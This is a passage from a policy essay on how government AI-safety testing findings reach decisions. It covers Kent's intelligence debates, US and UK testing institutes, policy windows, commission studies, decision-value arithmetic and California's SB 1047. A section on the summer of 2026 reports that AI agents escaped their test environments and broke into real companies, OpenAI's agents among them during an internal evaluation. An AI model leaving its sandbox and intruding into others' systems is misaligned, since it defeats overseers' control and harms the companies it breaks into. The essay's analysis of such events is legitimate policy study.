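Warnings failed because analysts and officials were too far apart. Analysts feared missing something, so they warned too often. Officials knew this, and knew how much work a warning caused, since even a minor crisis in a small country might occupy a hundred people. Kent said that a warning was complete only when the recipient had heard it, believed it and acted on it, even just by calling a meeting.

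His main example of excessive closeness was the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Kent later asked the government's four leading Soviet experts what they had thought at the time, and all four admitted they had agreed with the estimate. The CIA's director, John McCone, had doubted it, but only on a hunch.

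The analysts in this story had made the same assumption as their readers. Nobody had bullied them into it, and a separate organisation would not have protected them from it. Davis suggests assigning someone to build the best case for the opposite view. For an AI test, that person might argue that the model has a dangerous ability the testers failed to bring out, because failing a task doesn't prove that a model can't do it.

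Some recent writers side with Kendall. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Kent's separation has failed now that information is so abundant. A paper from fp21, a foreign policy think tank, compares the usual arrangement with one in which analysts work inside policy offices. It argues that separate analysts often write irrelevant reports, and that layers of managers review those reports too slowly to keep up with events. These complaints are plausible, but they don't address Kent's worry about drift.

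The two sides are easier to reconcile if closeness can vary during an assessment. A minister's staff can help choose the question and can discuss the results at length, as long as they have no say over the testers' methods or findings. This arrangement, which resembles Kent's compromise, would not stop a sponsor from choosing a convenient question, so the testers should also publish the terms of reference.

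### The American centre and the White House

CAISSI has had reason to worry about being too far from decision-makers and about being too close to them. The export controls on Anthropic's models are an example of distance, since CAISSI's tests seem to have had little influence on them.

The centre's director also lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The head of NIST has been filling in. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The centre has only $10 million a year to spend.

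Then, in the autumn, officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. The two would not give their names because they feared repercussions for current staff.

The story says critics of the change worry that the White House could politicise the centre's work, and that someone might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. It says others think that being closer to President Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is essentially Kent's argument with Kendall, and both sides could be right, because the centre's findings might reach the president's advisers within hours but never reach anyone else.

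The new arrangement probably didn't cause the reports to stop, because they had stopped by August and the Associated Press described the request to staff as recent in November. The same people could still have wanted both changes. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

There would be better evidence of the centre's independence if it started publishing again and some of its reports embarrassed the White House or a large AI company. The critics' fears would then look exaggerated. But with a small budget and an acting head, the centre is not in a strong position to publish such a report. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, perhaps simply because it wants a competent tester. Still, the centre's reputation would benefit if its most visible supporters did not include a company whose models it tests.

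### Britain's dependence on voluntary access

AISI has a formal place near the centre of power and a much larger budget. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, the AI minister said that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026). He argued that the government needs its own experts because it can't rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their products.

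But AISI relies on those companies for access to their products before release. A company that disliked one report could withhold its next model, and the testers know this. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, though outsiders would find it hard to tell. This reliance becomes more awkward if AISI's findings support new rules for the same companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

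A foreign government could also interrupt this access. Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported on September 24, 2026, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) recounts their report and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

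A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. This is reasonable if a model can find flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The official also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to the institute. Testers can sometimes examine a model after its release instead, but Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to a group of American organisations. Until Anthropic released it more widely, AISI could tell ministers little about the model from its own tests.

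The British government responded by negotiating. Narayan told Parliament on October 12 that it had spent several weeks talking to the companies and the US government, including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. On October 11, the Telegraph had reported that the US government had reversed its request. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

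It is unclear why Washington changed its mind. AISI's closeness to the prime minister may have helped, since a university laboratory could hardly have raised the matter at the United Nations. But the reversal restored a favour and gave AISI no right of access. Narayan said that AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon and did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Only a law could give AISI access that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the companies and of Washington.

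### How secrecy affects use

Both institutes know things they can't publish. A full account of how a model turned a flaw in hospital software into a working attack would show attackers how to do the same, and companies will not share unreleased models with testers who reveal commercial secrets. How much this secrecy matters depends on how the findings are used.

A secret assessment can still directly change a decision, because one briefing to the right person may be enough. In June 2026, two White House offices cited security concerns in asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A private test may have prompted the request, but the public can't tell whether one did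 or whether the test was sound.

The same difficulty arose when the government relaxed a restriction on Anthropic. It had forced the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, then let Mythos return on a limited basis. In a letter quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". That work may have fixed a serious problem, but readers can't tell from that phrase what the problem was or how much of it remained.

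Secrecy reduces conceptual use much more. The finance officials in the hospital case changed their view because they happened to read another ministry's report, which they would probably never have seen if it had been secret. Members of parliament also can't use a secret finding to question a minister or amend a bill.

Secrecy may even make symbolic use easier. A minister who says that secret tests justify a policy can draw on their authority without showing the evidence. Opponents can't check the claim, and the testers, who could, are not free to speak. Burnham's office published AISI's letter on the day he quoted it, so MPs could at least compare his account with the text.

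When the methods are secret, readers can judge findings only by who did the work and who checked it, so independence matters most for the findings that the public never sees. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. It gives the director of the National Security Agency the power both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the system's credibility because no outside expert can catch errors. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the White House has also declined to publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models.

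The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. But because they depend on the government, and the ones the Federation suggests already work under defence contracts, they would be better placed to catch a technical mistake than to resist pressure from the Pentagon.

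Testers can also publish part of a secret report. In the hospital case, they could announce the nine-hour figure, the number of attempts and the general method, and withhold the details of the attack until hospitals had installed the fix. A few legislators with security clearance could read the full version and tell colleagues whether the public summary was fair, though they could not explain why.

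### Stating uncertainty

Officials can mishandle uncertainty by forgetting it or by using it as an excuse. Kent often saw them forget it. His analysts used "probable" to mean odds of about three to one. He said everybody understood this on the day the analysts issued a judgement, but readers gradually came to treat it as a yes or a no. Analysts also found a settled judgement very hard to reopen.

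The odds matter because even good judgements will often be wrong. If analysts make four independent judgements, each with three-to-one odds of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Testers can put the odds in the same sentence as the finding, so that anyone who copies the finding also copies the odds. They can also give a date on which they will repeat the test, since a result for one AI model may be out of date within months.

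The opposite mistake is to say that nothing can be done until the evidence is certain. An assessment can make this harder by helping officials work out how likely a danger has to be before a precaution is worth its cost. For a simple precaution:

act if chance of harm > cost of the precaution ÷ (share of the harm it prevents × size of the harm)

Suppose the three-day limit would cost hospitals $10 million a year and prevent half of successful attacks. Suppose also that each successful attack would do $100 million of damage, including the harm to patients. The limit is then worth having if the yearly chance of a successful attack is above 10 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 20%.

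If the testers put the chance between 30% and 70%, they are very unsure, but their uncertainty gives the minister no reason to wait, because the whole range is above the 20% threshold for acting. If they put it between 10% and 40%, the uncertainty matters, and the minister could reasonably pay for more tests or start with the hospitals most at risk. The testers should supply the range and leave the minister to decide how much weight to give patient safety.

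Numerical probabilities work badly when nobody can give a sensible range, as with some forms of losing control of AI, because an invented percentage would only look precise. Kent divided statements into facts, secrets that somebody could in principle discover, and things that nobody can know yet, and testers could sort their claims in the same way. How a model behaved in 1,000 trials is a fact. What a company's unreleased model can do is a secret that better access would reveal. Nobody can know yet how people will use that model in five years. A minister who wants to delay until the evidence improves should have to say which kind of evidence would improve, and how.

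Testers whose uncertain warnings go unheeded may be tempted to exaggerate. Kent thought a conclusion that went beyond the evidence would really jolt officials, but he rejected this approach as neither honest nor prudent. False alarms also damage analysts' credibility, and some are unavoidable. If testers warn about every serious danger that has a 25% chance of happening, about three out of four of those dangers will not happen, even if the testers judged every probability correctly.

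The testers should tell officials this before the first warning, and keep a public record of their forecasts where security allows. Officials could then check whether events the testers had given a 25% chance happened about a quarter of the time. With only a few such forecasts a year, it would take a long time to tell whether a good record came from skill or luck.

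## Timing, crises and the chance to act

Officials can trust a finding and still do nothing with it, because ministers have already decided or because nobody yet wants to act. After a disaster or a scandal, the same officials may act within weeks. American national security commissions and the AI decisions of 2026 partly support the common view that events drive policy and assessments make little difference, but they also suggest that governments in a hurry tend to use plans that somebody has already prepared.

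### Policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people involved in federal health and transport policy. He wanted to know why a subject that officials had ignored for years could suddenly get their full attention. He concluded that three things develop separately, mostly in the hands of different people:

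- **Problems.** Officials start to treat a condition as a problem when a statistic gets worse, a disaster happens or an existing programme draws complaints.
- **Solutions.** Specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups work on proposals for years and drop the impractical ones. Many of them already have a favourite solution and are looking for a problem to attach it to.
- **Politics.** Elections, new ministers, the public mood and organised interests affect what leaders are willing to do.

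A policy window is the short period in which all three come together. Some windows open predictably, such as when a budget is due each year or a law expires, while others open after an accident. Even then, someone usually has to connect the proposal to the problem and persuade politicians to adopt it. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. A window closes when attention moves on, officials feel they have dealt with the matter, or the minister who cared about it leaves.

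In the invented hospital case, suppose the ministry receives the nine-hour finding in a quiet month. The three-day limit is a possible solution, but hospitals object to the cost and the minister does not want to fight them. Then an attack shuts down several hospitals, and for a few weeks the minister can overrule the objections. If the researchers have a draft of the limit ready, the ministry may well adopt it. If they need another three months for outside review, the ministry will probably adopt something else, perhaps a product that a software firm has been trying to sell it.

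Policy windows are much easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. If a researcher decides that a window was open because policy changed, the theory can't be proved wrong. A fair test needs a sign of a window that doesn't depend on whether policy changed, such as a recent disaster.

### Fifty-one American commissions

In his 2011 book *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Jordan Tama ran a test of this kind on all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He counted a panel as a commission if it was temporary and purely advisory, included at least one private citizen and had no more than four years to report. He separated crisis commissions, which the executive branch or Congress created after a disaster or scandal, from agenda commissions, which they created in quieter times to advance a policy.

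*Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews with a reply from Tama, discusses the two ways he measured the impact of commissions. He checked whether the government had adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commission members, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95. The commission on the September 11 attacks scored highest, at 4.61, and one on women in the armed forces scored 1.33.

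Tama's statistical tests linked greater impact for commissions to three conditions: a crisis, a sponsor in the executive branch rather than Congress, and a narrow mandate. *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, gives some of his figures. When the executive branch created a commission in response to a crisis, about half of its recommendations were implemented, compared with about 31% for commissions without a crisis. The first group included only commissions with executive branch sponsors, so the crisis alone may account for less than the full gap.

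Tama argues that a crisis makes the existing policy unpopular, but politicians still need to know what to replace it with. A unanimous report by respected people from both parties gives them something to agree on. The executive branch can appoint a panel faster than Congress can, and usually a less divided one, so its panel is more likely to finish while the crisis still makes change possible. Giving the panel a narrow question makes it easier for members to agree and to campaign for their proposals afterwards.

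Tama thinks technical expertise is not usually what makes a commission persuasive. This is discouraging for bodies like AISI and CAISI, which have technical skill but no members rival politicians would feel obliged to follow.

Tama's theory also implies that a commission can have a large effect even if its sponsor wanted it mainly for show. In 2004 President George W. Bush created a commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, largely to relieve political pressure after inspectors found none in Iraq. It reported in March 2005 with 74 proposals. Bush told agency heads to explain how they would carry out each proposal, and a White House adviser met with them often to press those who were reluctant. Within a year the FBI had a new national security branch, which its director had opposed. A Justice Department official told Tama that the reforms "wouldn't have happened but for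 the commission".

The main weakness of the statistics is that Tama's data include only commissions. A government under pressure after a disaster may change its policy with or without a report, so measuring the report's effect would require comparing crises that led to a commission with crises that didn't. The attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 is an example of the second kind. Tama argued in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion* that an independent commission might help, but Republican senators blocked the bill to create one. His case studies partly make up for this missing comparison, because officials in them describe what would have happened without a commission.

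The ratings are also rough, and some rest on as few as two interviews. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, pointed out that a commission on terrorism scored 3.08 although the government had adopted none of its main proposals in the following year and a half. A commission on the intelligence agencies scored only 2.78, although Johnson thought it had quietly improved how they worked. He had been an assistant to that commission's chair, so he knew its work well but was not a neutral judge. Amy Zegart found that intelligence reviews of the 1990s had changed very little. Her findings differ from Tama's partly because she asked whether agencies had carried out the recommendations, while he asked only whether the government had adopted them.

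A crisis doesn't always change policy. In the 1960s, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission in response to riots in American cities, but politicians dismissed its recommendations after it named white racism as a cause. In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and there were solutions, but political conditions didn't favor acting on them.

A crisis isn't always necessary. Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 with a broad mandate and not in response to any particular disaster, so on Tama's theory it should have done badly. Within two years of the commission's March 2020 report, the government had at least partly implemented 58% of its 82 recommendations. (Tama's 31% is for full adoption, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.) The commission's staff had turned 54 of the recommendations into draft laws, and its members included legislators with influence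 over the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The pandemic had disrupted ordinary lobbying, so lawmakers who needed material could use the commission's drafts. That year's bill included 22 of the commission's provisions.

FDD has an interest in this account because it houses the commission's successor project, but the number of provisions in the law is easy to check. The case suggests that assessors can plan for a predictable opportunity instead of waiting for a disaster.

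### A plan that came too early

The Hart-Rudman commission, named after the two former senators who led it, studied threats to the United States for two and a half years. On January 31, 2001, its 14 members, seven from each party, unanimously approved 50 recommendations. The commission warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years, and proposed a National Homeland Security Agency to combine the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and other bodies.

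Few people paid attention to the report. The Los Angeles Times covered the plan in *New Anti-Terror Cabinet Agency Urged*, but the New York Times published nothing on the report when it came out. Washington Post columnist Richard Cohen, quoted in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded*, later admitted that he knew a member of one of the government's terrorism commissions but had been too busy to talk to him.

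Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a bill for the new agency in March. Congress held hearings but took no further action. According to Salon's *We predicted it* (2001), published two days after the September 11 attacks, Hart believed that the White House had "shut it down". In May, President Bush had asked Vice President Dick Cheney for a new study of domestic terrorism and given FEMA the job of coordinating the response. Cheney's recommendations were due by October 1.

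A month after the attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that followed the commission's recommendations in language similar to Thornberry's. That bill also stalled. Bush preferred a small coordinating office in the White House and did not propose a full department until June 2002. He signed the law creating it that November. The Department of Homeland Security's history lists the commission's report and Thornberry's bill as the first steps towards its creation.

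The commission probably influenced the form of the new department. It had proposed merging several of the same agencies before the attack, so the idea can't have come from the attack. Tama makes the stronger claim that the department might never have existed without the commission. This is harder to show, because such a severe attack would have put pressure on any government to reorganise.

Lieberman became the plan's main champion only after the attacks, so a report's most important sponsor may be someone who played no part in commissioning it. A sponsor like this can also emerge without a disaster. Neither Bush nor Congress adopted most of the Iraq Study Group's main proposals in 2006, but senior officials from Barack Obama's presidential campaign told Tama that they had deliberately based his plan for ending the war on the group's report.

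The delay did harm, though perhaps less than it seems. Rudman said adopting every recommendation at once would not have prevented the attacks, because there was too little time to carry them out. Hart said he would have guessed the first major attack would be small nuclear weapons in three cities. Congress therefore responded to hijacked airliners with a ready-made plan from people who had been worried about something quite different. The plan may have suited both dangers, but politicians were in a hurry and had little opportunity to check.

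### Research that came too late

The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) had the opposite problem. Congress created it in 1980 as a ten-year study of acid rain to give lawmakers a sound scientific basis for clean-air legislation. It cost about half a billion dollars.

For most of the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan resisted new controls on acid rain, arguing that the science was unsettled. George H. W. Bush, who had promised action on acid rain, became president in 1989 and proposed cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons a year. Bills in Congress had contained similar targets since the early 1980s. Bush signed the Clean Air Act amendments in November 1990. NAPAP's integrated assessment, which was meant to bring the science together for lawmakers, came out in 1991, after the amendments had become law.

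Besides being late, the assessment had important gaps in its treatment of the costs and benefits that mattered most to the decision, according to the evaluation *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*. Lawmakers needed to know what a given cut would cost and achieve, but much of the research was about how acid rain formed and how it affected lakes and forests. In *NAPAP*, Milton Russell of the University of Tennessee praised an "unprecedented body of scientific research" but judged the attempt to guide the law only partly successful.

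The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* gives the programme more credit, presenting the 1990 amendments as the programme's legacy. Ten years of research may well have helped persuade lawmakers that acid rain was real, even without a final report, but the fact that the research came first doesn't prove that it did.

The stronger case for NAPAP rests on its work after Congress passed the amendments, which asked the programme to report periodically on how well they worked. NAPAP's *Biennial Report to Congress* contained the first evaluation of the controls' costs, benefits and effectiveness. According to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*, a later report concluded that the controls had cut emissions far more than required, at a fraction of the predicted cost. Results like these can protect a policy from repeal. NAPAP now had a clearer question to answer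 than its original one, because there was a specific law to evaluate.

Hart and Rudman's plan could wait for a political opportunity because a proposal to reorganise government is still usable a year later. NAPAP's assessment missed its only chance to shape the 1990 law. For most subjects, then, it is safer to finish early than late. AI test results are an exception, because the technology may have changed by the time anyone wants them.

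### Mythos and the American executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would restrict access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so much better at hacking than its predecessors. The company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The warning came from the developer, not from a published government assessment.

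About two months later, on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directed agencies to strengthen the government's computer defences within 30 days and to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. It also gave them 60 days to develop the classified hacking tests and a voluntary framework for using them. Developers of the most capable models would be able to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other "trusted partners". The order expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

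The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mentions neither Mythos nor any assessment, only "new national security considerations". But its timing and heavy emphasis on hacking fit Anthropic's disclosure. It also calls for trusted partners to get early access to powerful models to protect critical infrastructure, which is very close to what Anthropic had done in April. Officials could have thought of this independently, but the resemblance makes the company's disclosure the most likely reason for the order.

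The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks are similar to those in President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had revoked on his first day back in office. NIST also already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after their release. The Trump administration therefore used some of the same tools as its predecessor once it had a reason to act, even though it had rejected that administration's approach to AI.

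Bargaining seems to have determined the length of the access period. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allowed 30. An assessment could have shown how long a thorough test takes and how much testers would miss by stopping early, but there is no public evidence that anyone used one. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review period might be too short to identify the risks.

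### The escaped agents and the August framework

During the summer, AI agents got out of their test environments and broke into real companies, including Hugging Face. The White House finalised its voluntary framework in early August, only weeks after the break-ins, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The timing alone does not show that the break-ins prompted the framework.

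The dates don't support that assumption. The June order had already required a framework by August 1, and officials met the deadline. At most, the incidents could have changed the framework's contents. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because the White House did not publish the framework, and the official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave no details. The available information suggests that officials still focused on the question they had set in June, how well a model can hack. That is different from testing whether an agent will leave its environment without permission, although a model that is good at hacking will find it easier to get out.

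The incidents had a clearer effect on public debate. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 article by Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, reports that escapes involving agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google intensified discussion about AI's dangers and whether to slow its development.

### Britain's measures of October 12

On October 12, 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced several measures that had different origins.

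| Measure | What the government promised | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Defending government systems with AI | An urgent extension of existing work | Results of two government pilots |
| Responding to incidents involving AI agents | Plans drawn up with the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI | The summer's incidents |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | To consider changes, such as the reporting of near misses | The incidents, and a bill already before Parliament |
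| Verifying claims about AI systems | To explore how British hardware expertise could help | No clear prompt |

The pilots are the best example here of an assessment leading to a decision. Narayan told Parliament that they had used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments (about 75 per department). He did not say how serious the flaws were or how many of them ordinary tools would have found, so the figure shows there was plenty to fix but not how much AI helped. The decision was also easy because it built on something officials were already doing, as the redesigned letters did in the American city trials.

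The bill is an example of a predictable chance to act. It was already in the House of Lords, so ministers could consider an amendment without finding time for a new law. They had promised only to consider changes, and the bill could be amended only until it passed.

AI companies also added to the pressure. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that the public had recently heard "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees, and that the government had to take such warnings seriously. His written statement praised AISI's work at length but did not attribute any of the new measures to a particular AISI finding. AISI may still have influenced the measures through private advice.

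### Do events or assessments drive policy?

On this evidence, events and company disclosures influenced when governments acted in 2026 more than government assessments did. No published government assessment seems to have prompted the American order. The British plans for agent incidents followed real incidents, although researchers had warned about loss of control for years. Gladstone AI's 2024 report covered the same danger, but it was published when there was no crisis and had no visible effect.

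The usual view is that prepared assessments determine what a government does once it has decided to act. The examples of the Department of Homeland Security and the cyber commission's 22 provisions support this. The 2026 cases support a weaker claim, that officials reuse earlier ideas, which need not rest on any assessment of the risk. For example, Biden's order was a set of instructions to agencies, and the 30-day period was apparently a compromise. A prepared assessment has to compete with other material that is ready to use, including old bills and lobbyists' drafts.

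Events are also harder to separate from assessments in AI than in most fields. Anthropic learned what Mythos could do by testing it, and its decision to restrict the model became news around the world. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation. In both cases, a test produced the event that got politicians' attention. Government testers could therefore create an opportunity for policy change themselves if they found something alarming enough and could publish it.

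So far, companies have had more control than governments over when dangerous AI abilities become public, because a company usually discovers them first and can choose when to announce them. Anthropic's disclosure was useful, but a company can also gain from announcing that its product is too powerful to release, and it may prefer not to disclose an embarrassing result. If policy depends on disclosures, governments will hear most about the risks that companies are willing to discuss.

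### How quickly AI findings go stale

An assessment prepared before a crisis helps only if it is still accurate when the crisis comes, and new models can make it outdated within months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had reached Mythos 5.1 by late September. The gap between closed and open models has also been shrinking, so an official who relied on an old estimate of it would have expected too much time to prepare.

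A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose windows open at random, and that the average wait for one is known. Then:

chance that a window opens while a finding is still valid = 1 − e^(−shelf life ÷ average wait)

If policy windows open at random, once every four years on average, a flood risk study that stays accurate for ten years has a 92% chance of lasting until the next one opens. An AI test result that stays accurate for six months has a 12% chance. Even if frequent incidents cut the average wait to one year, the AI result's chance rises only to 39%.

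Testers could raise these odds by repeating the test every six months, so that a recent result is always available. They wouldn't need to repeat the whole assessment, because some parts stay valid longer than others. In the hospital case, the nine-hour figure might be out of date by the following spring. The method for measuring it would last longer, and the principle that hospitals should fix serious flaws before attackers can exploit them might last for decades. The ministry could write the principle into law and put the number of days allowed for fixes in a schedule that officials update after each test.

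Some recommendations depend very little on the latest figures. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe a guide for policymakers, written with the support of the Montreal AI institute Mila. The guide advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities and limit how far harm can spread, instead of relying only on predictions. Working backups help a hospital whether an attack takes nine hours or nine minutes to prepare. But ministers deciding whether to restrict a particular model still need to know what it can do, and general resilience costs money that they could spend on something else.

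For those decisions, a standing institute has an advantage over a temporary commission because it can keep staff and test systems ready and examine a new model within days of an incident. But testers who have only a week may miss an ability they would have found in a month.

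## When a finding decides a policy

An AI test can be accurate, trusted and finished on time without affecting a policy decision. AI policy has few clear cases of a finding directly changing a specific decision. Most of them concern a safeguard in one product, the urgency of official advice or particular clauses of a law. The bigger choice of whether to regulate at all seldom depends on a finding.

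### Four conditions

For an assessment to have this kind of instrumental use, four things have to be true:

- Somebody is about to make a decision.
- The person who receives the finding has the authority to make it.
- The finding can tell the options apart.
- At least one of the results that the assessors might get would change the choice.

The invented hospital case met all of these conditions, because the health ministry could set the number of days itself and the nine-hour figure favoured three days over thirty. The same figure would have done little to help a minister choose between a new cyber agency and a bigger budget for the existing one, because fast attacks are a reason to do either. Gladstone AI gave the State Department many findings, but the bureau that received them could not pass the laws Gladstone proposed.

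Carol Weiss's eight circumstances cover much of this, but she did not list the last condition separately, and it is easy to miss. An official can know exactly which information is missing and still be certain to make the same choice whatever it shows. Anyone who commissions a test can check for this beforehand with simple arithmetic.

### What a test result is worth

Suppose a government can delay the release of an AI model. The delay does society 10 units of harm, but prevents 200 units if the model is dangerous. By the same rule as for the hospitals' three-day limit, delay prevents more harm than it causes, on average, if the chance of danger is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. Before any test, officials put that chance at 2%, so they would allow the release.

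Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule:

chance after an alarm = (0.02 × 0.8) ÷ [(0.02 × 0.8) + (0.98 × 0.1)] = 0.016 ÷ 0.114 = 14%

That is well above 5%, so officials should delay after an alarm, even though about six in seven alarms will be false.

The value of the test is the average loss it saves. Without it, officials always release the model and lose 0.02 × 200, or 4, on average. With it, they pay 10 for a delay in the 11.4% of cases that produce an alarm, and suffer the harm in the 0.4% of cases where a dangerous model passes:

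average loss with the test = (0.114 × 10) + (0.004 × 200) = 1.94

value of the test = 4 − 1.94 = about 2.1

The government should run the test only if its expense and the loss from waiting for it total no more than 2.1. If the delay of 10 stands for twenty weeks, a test that holds up every release by four weeks causes a loss of 2, which leaves 0.1 for the expense of the testing itself.

A test with more false alarms can be worth nothing at all:

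| | 10% false alarms | 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| How often the alarm goes off | 11.4% | 50.6% |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 14% | 3.2% |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Best choice after an alarm | Delay | Release |
| Value of the test | 2.1 | 0 |

If the test's false-alarm rate is 50%, officials should release the model whatever the result. Reducing that rate to below about 31% would allow the result to change the decision, but improving the test to catch every dangerous model would not, because an alarm would still raise the chance that the model is dangerous to only 3.9%. Testers naturally worry about missing a dangerous model, but when danger is rare, false alarms can do more to make a test useless for a decision.

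The better test can change the decision only if the minister's initial estimate of the chance of danger is between about 0.7% and 19%. A minister below that range will release the model even after an alarm, and one above it will delay even after a pass. A minister may also consider drawbacks of delay that the testers left out. If a fight with a powerful company made delay seem four times as bad, the threshold for delaying would rise from 5% to 20%, and a 14% chance of danger would no longer be enough to justify it. This minister would seem to outsiders to be ignoring the evidence, but the disagreement would be over how bad delay would be.

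Testers can't estimate these numbers with much confidence, because measuring how often a test catches dangerous models would require many models already known to be dangerous. The calculation also covers only one decision, and officials may learn something useful for the next release from a result that can't change this one. But even a rough calculation would help testers identify some tests that can't change the decision.

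### How committees of Congress used assessments

Lawmakers often have a position before an assessment arrives. The political scientist David Whiteman examined what they then do with it in a 1985 article, *The Fate of Policy Analysis in Congressional Decision Making*, which looked at how congressional committees used studies by the Office of Technology Assessment. He separated three kinds of use:

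- **Substantive use:** the committee has no firm position and uses the study to form one.
- **Elaborative use:** the committee has settled on a general approach and uses the study to extend or refine it.
- **Strategic use:** the committee has settled its position and uses the study to defend it.

Whiteman found strategic use more common than substantive use. This fits the arithmetic, since a committee that has already taken sides may be too sure of its position for any result to change it. The lie detector study also fits Whiteman's finding, because its sponsor, Jack Brooks, was already a critic of the administration's plan.

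Committees had usually asked for these studies, so the studies were more likely to be used in some way. Whiteman's results are therefore a poor guide to what happens to reports that nobody in Congress requested. They also come from one legislature and from an agency that avoided recommendations.

The elaborative category is the most useful one for AI policy. It covers politicians who have decided to act but not how, and a report can change much of what they do. Most discussions of whether a report "worked" leave them out, comparing only politicians with open minds and those who just want support for a position they already hold. Strictly, whenever a report changes a clause in the policy, that is instrumental use.

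### California's veto and its expert group

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most powerful AI models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

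That same month he asked three academics and policy experts to report on suitable safeguards: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, which made it harder for industry to dismiss the group as campaigners for regulation, though a governor looking for political cover might well choose someone with her views.

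*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had an unusually good chance of instrumental use, because Wiener was likely to introduce another bill and the report's sponsor would decide whether to sign it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and released the final version on June 17. They offered principles for lawmakers but declined to argue for or against any particular bill.

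Their central recommendation was "trust but verify", meaning that the state should make developers disclose more and let outsiders check the disclosures. They argued from history as well as tests. Tobacco companies had suppressed independent research, and oil companies had known more about climate change than they told the public. Their evidence on AI companies came from an index that scored 14 major developers on openness. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risks, and 15% for what happened once people were using the models.

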